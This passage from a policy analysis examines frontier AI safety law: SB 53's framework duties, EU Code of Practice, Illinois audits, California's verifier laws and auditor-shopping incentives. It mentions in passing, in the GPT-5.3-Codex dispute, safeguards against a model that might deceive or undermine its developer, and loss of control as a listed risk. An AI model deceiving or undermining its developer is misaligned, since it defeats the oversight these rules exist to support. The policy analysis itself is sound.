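A company can also use this freedom to weaken its framework. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the company makes the first decision about whether a change needs explaining. The act also leaves open which version binds the company during the 30 days before it must publish the new one.

Suppose a framework requires a company to meet a security standard before it releases a model. The model is ready, but the security work will take three more months, and each month of delay costs $50 million.

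| Choice | Direct cost |
|---|---|
| Wait for the security work | $150 million |
| Release the model and break the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Weaken the framework, then release the model | No fine, but a public justification |

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company with these duties. A court might find several violations, and a company caught breaking the law would also lose trust. But a company can avoid the fine altogether by rewriting its framework. SB 53 is therefore better at stopping companies from quietly ignoring their promises than from openly withdrawing them.

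Legislators could let companies tighten a framework immediately but require them to publish any weaker version 60 days before using it. This would prevent a company from dropping a rule as soon as it became expensive to follow. The company would also have to keep following a mistaken rule for two months, but that delay seems tolerable for most rules.

Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less. Suppose a company is 90 percent sure it can meet a demanding standard. If one violation carries a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $100,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. But its lawyers will also think about lawsuits and investors, and they can remove much of the risk by changing "we will" to "we aim to". A larger fine would make companies take their promises more seriously but also give them more reason to avoid making any.

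### Frameworks before and after January 2026

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law required. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its older Preparedness Framework. Having two documents lets a company leave its more ambitious promises out of the one it expects a court to enforce.

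That separation may not have legal effect, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the voluntary policies. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies no matter which document contains them.

Fifty-four days after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which fits the prediction that companies will promise less once their promises are enforceable. But Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, had loosened parts of its policy before the law existed, and expanded its public reporting in the same revision. OpenAI resumed tracking harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, which is evidence against the prediction. There are too few frameworks to separate the effect of the law from the effect of competition.

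The first prominent accusation that a company had broken its own framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release lacked safeguards against a model that might deceive or undermine its developer, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied, according to *Fortune*, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

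No court has ruled on the allegation. Before 2026, OpenAI's reading of its own ambiguous sentence would have settled the matter. Now the attorney general can ask a judge to decide what the sentence means. This makes companies' commitments more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to write commitments that are hard to violate.

Enforcement depends heavily on one official in each state. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, and that California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties. A company's violation may also stay hidden unless an employee reports it. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and lets them sue over retaliation. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier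 AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU also expects providers of systemic-risk models to write frameworks, but people outside the companies wrote most of the instructions for them. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission's AI Office organized the work. About a thousand participants joined from companies, universities and civil society. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

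Under the safety chapter, a company's framework must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk. It must reassess the framework at least once a year, record how and why it changed each version, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. California allows 30 days and lets companies redact what they publish.

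Signing the code is voluntary and does not protect a company from penalties. It gives the company a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that does not sign can expect more requests for information. The Commission can take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

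OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

The AI Office can organize a revision of the code without amending the AI Act. The Commission and a board of member-country representatives then assess whether the new version is adequate, and neither Parliament nor the Council votes on it. Under the code, reviews are expected at least every two years. Revision can still be slow even without a legislative vote. Drafting the first version took just over nine months, slightly longer than the Digital Omnibus took to amend the act itself. Changing one chapter should be quicker than writing the whole code, but a stricter version is useful mainly if companies sign it. Developers can therefore influence the text by threatening to leave, although the act's own duties limit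 what they would gain by leaving.

### Governments that license private regulators

Under the Code of Practice, a public office still checks the companies' work. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed sharing that job with private regulators. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private organizations to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these organizations. The organizations would write detailed requirements and compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government would supervise them and could revoke their licenses.

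In this system, a private regulator could add a test the same week researchers found a new way around a safeguard. Legislators would need to act only when they wanted a different outcome. The division of labor resembles SB 53's, except that the company no longer writes its own rules.

A private regulator's accident record is a poor measure of how well it prevents rare disasters. If the regulator approves safeguards that leave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, it still has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). A government that waited for accidents before revoking a license would usually discover a careless regulator too late. It would therefore also have to examine the regulator's tests, which takes the expertise that governments lack.

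Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify developers and so protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would give companies a reason to join without a mandate, but it would take away some injured people's right to compensation. If certification were lax, the public would give up that right without getting safer AI in return.

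An early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar bargain. A later version, which the California State Assembly analyzed, would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards that reflected emerging best practice. The final law has neither the legal shield nor the commission.

| Proposal or law | Who sets the safety standard | Must developers hire a verifier? | Who chooses the verifier |
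|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set methods | Yes | The developer |
| Ball | Private bodies, under government oversight | No, but certification limits lawsuits | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer, in its framework | Yes, from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No required standard; verifiers propose methods | No | The developer |
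| California's November 2026 recommendations | The state sets a baseline | Yes | Possibly the state |

The November recommendations come closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them, according to the Governor of California.

### Illinois's audits and California's verifiers

Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors each year. The auditors get access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results.

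Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. The audit makes it harder for a company to break its framework unnoticed, but it does little to fix a weak framework, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows it. If a framework promised three days of model testing instead of thirty, an auditor could still find that the company had complied.

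California's September 2026 laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so the statute doesn't fix a particular test. The agency must regularly review its designation criteria and revise them as technology and best practices change. Verifiers report on their methods to the agency and legislature every year.

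If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is a much weaker incentive to be audited than the protection Ball proposed, and an audit that found serious faults could help the plaintiff.

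AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom brought some deadlines forward with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. Key work on the registry, which the law required by January 2029, is now due by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom didn't need a new statute because the laws set only the latest dates allowed. Moving the start of the ban on unregistered auditors would still require the legislature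 to act.

Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper reports that under the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would have licensed verification organizations for large developers to hire. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system is feasible.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Auditors who compete for customers have a reason to find fewer problems. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate and three auditors have 90, 70 and 40 percent chances of noticing.

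| How the developer gets its audit | Chance that the inadequate safeguards pass |
|---|---|
| The state assigns an auditor at random | 33% |
| The developer hires the most lenient auditor | 60% |
| The developer gets private opinions from all three and publishes the best | 75% |

The last figure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4), assuming the auditors reach their conclusions independently. A law could stop this practice by requiring developers to disclose every audit they commission, but developers could still hire the most lenient auditor.

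SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for passing. The verifier can still hope to be hired again next year, which is the "soft pressure" that a METR employee described to California senators.

Legislators also weakened one safeguard in AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026, includes both versions), so an auditor who hopes to join a leading AI company can apply once the report is finished. The final law also bars auditors with any interest or relationship likely to impair their independence, but a hope of future employment is hard to prove.

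Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

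The experiment supports the November proposal to let California assign auditors. But the researchers changed several things at once, and they could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again. No instrument can measure the true safety of a frontier model, so two AI evaluators might disagree without either being dishonest. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. California could start by having a second team repeat some of the tests, since a result that nobody can reproduce is a warning sign even when the true answer is unknown.

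### Disclosure as evidence for later laws

*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a way to learn what to regulate. It argues that the law can ease an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, by making companies disclose evidence that legislators can use in later laws. On this view, the framework duty can be worthwhile even if companies set themselves modest standards.

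Singer and colleagues think disclosure is not enough. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also warn that early implementation decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be, will affect the state's risk management for years. Even a flexible statute can therefore lock in the habits and templates that officials and companies adopt in the first year.

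Several contributors to the study have since joined organizations it concerns. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report, now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen works at the Office of Emergency Services. Ball, who was in the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. They finished their work on the study before moving, and the stronger evaluation it calls for would not reduce the demands on either AI company. But the study is partly an assessment of "trust but verify" by people who developed the idea.

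The first year gives their argument only limited support. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, the event that did most to restart the debate in California. The state receives summaries of internal-use risks, but the act provides only for incident reports and employee disclosures to go to the legislature. Companies also use different thresholds and can redact their frameworks, which makes the published evidence harder to compare.

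SB 53 is weaker still on verification, because it gives no agency the power to inspect a lab or run its own tests on a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that "mere transparency is insufficient", and California's own recommendations a year later called for mandatory independent testing.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of protected employees' disclosures. Legislators may learn more from it than from the reports on critical safety incidents, because an employee can report that a company has broken its framework even when nobody has been hurt.
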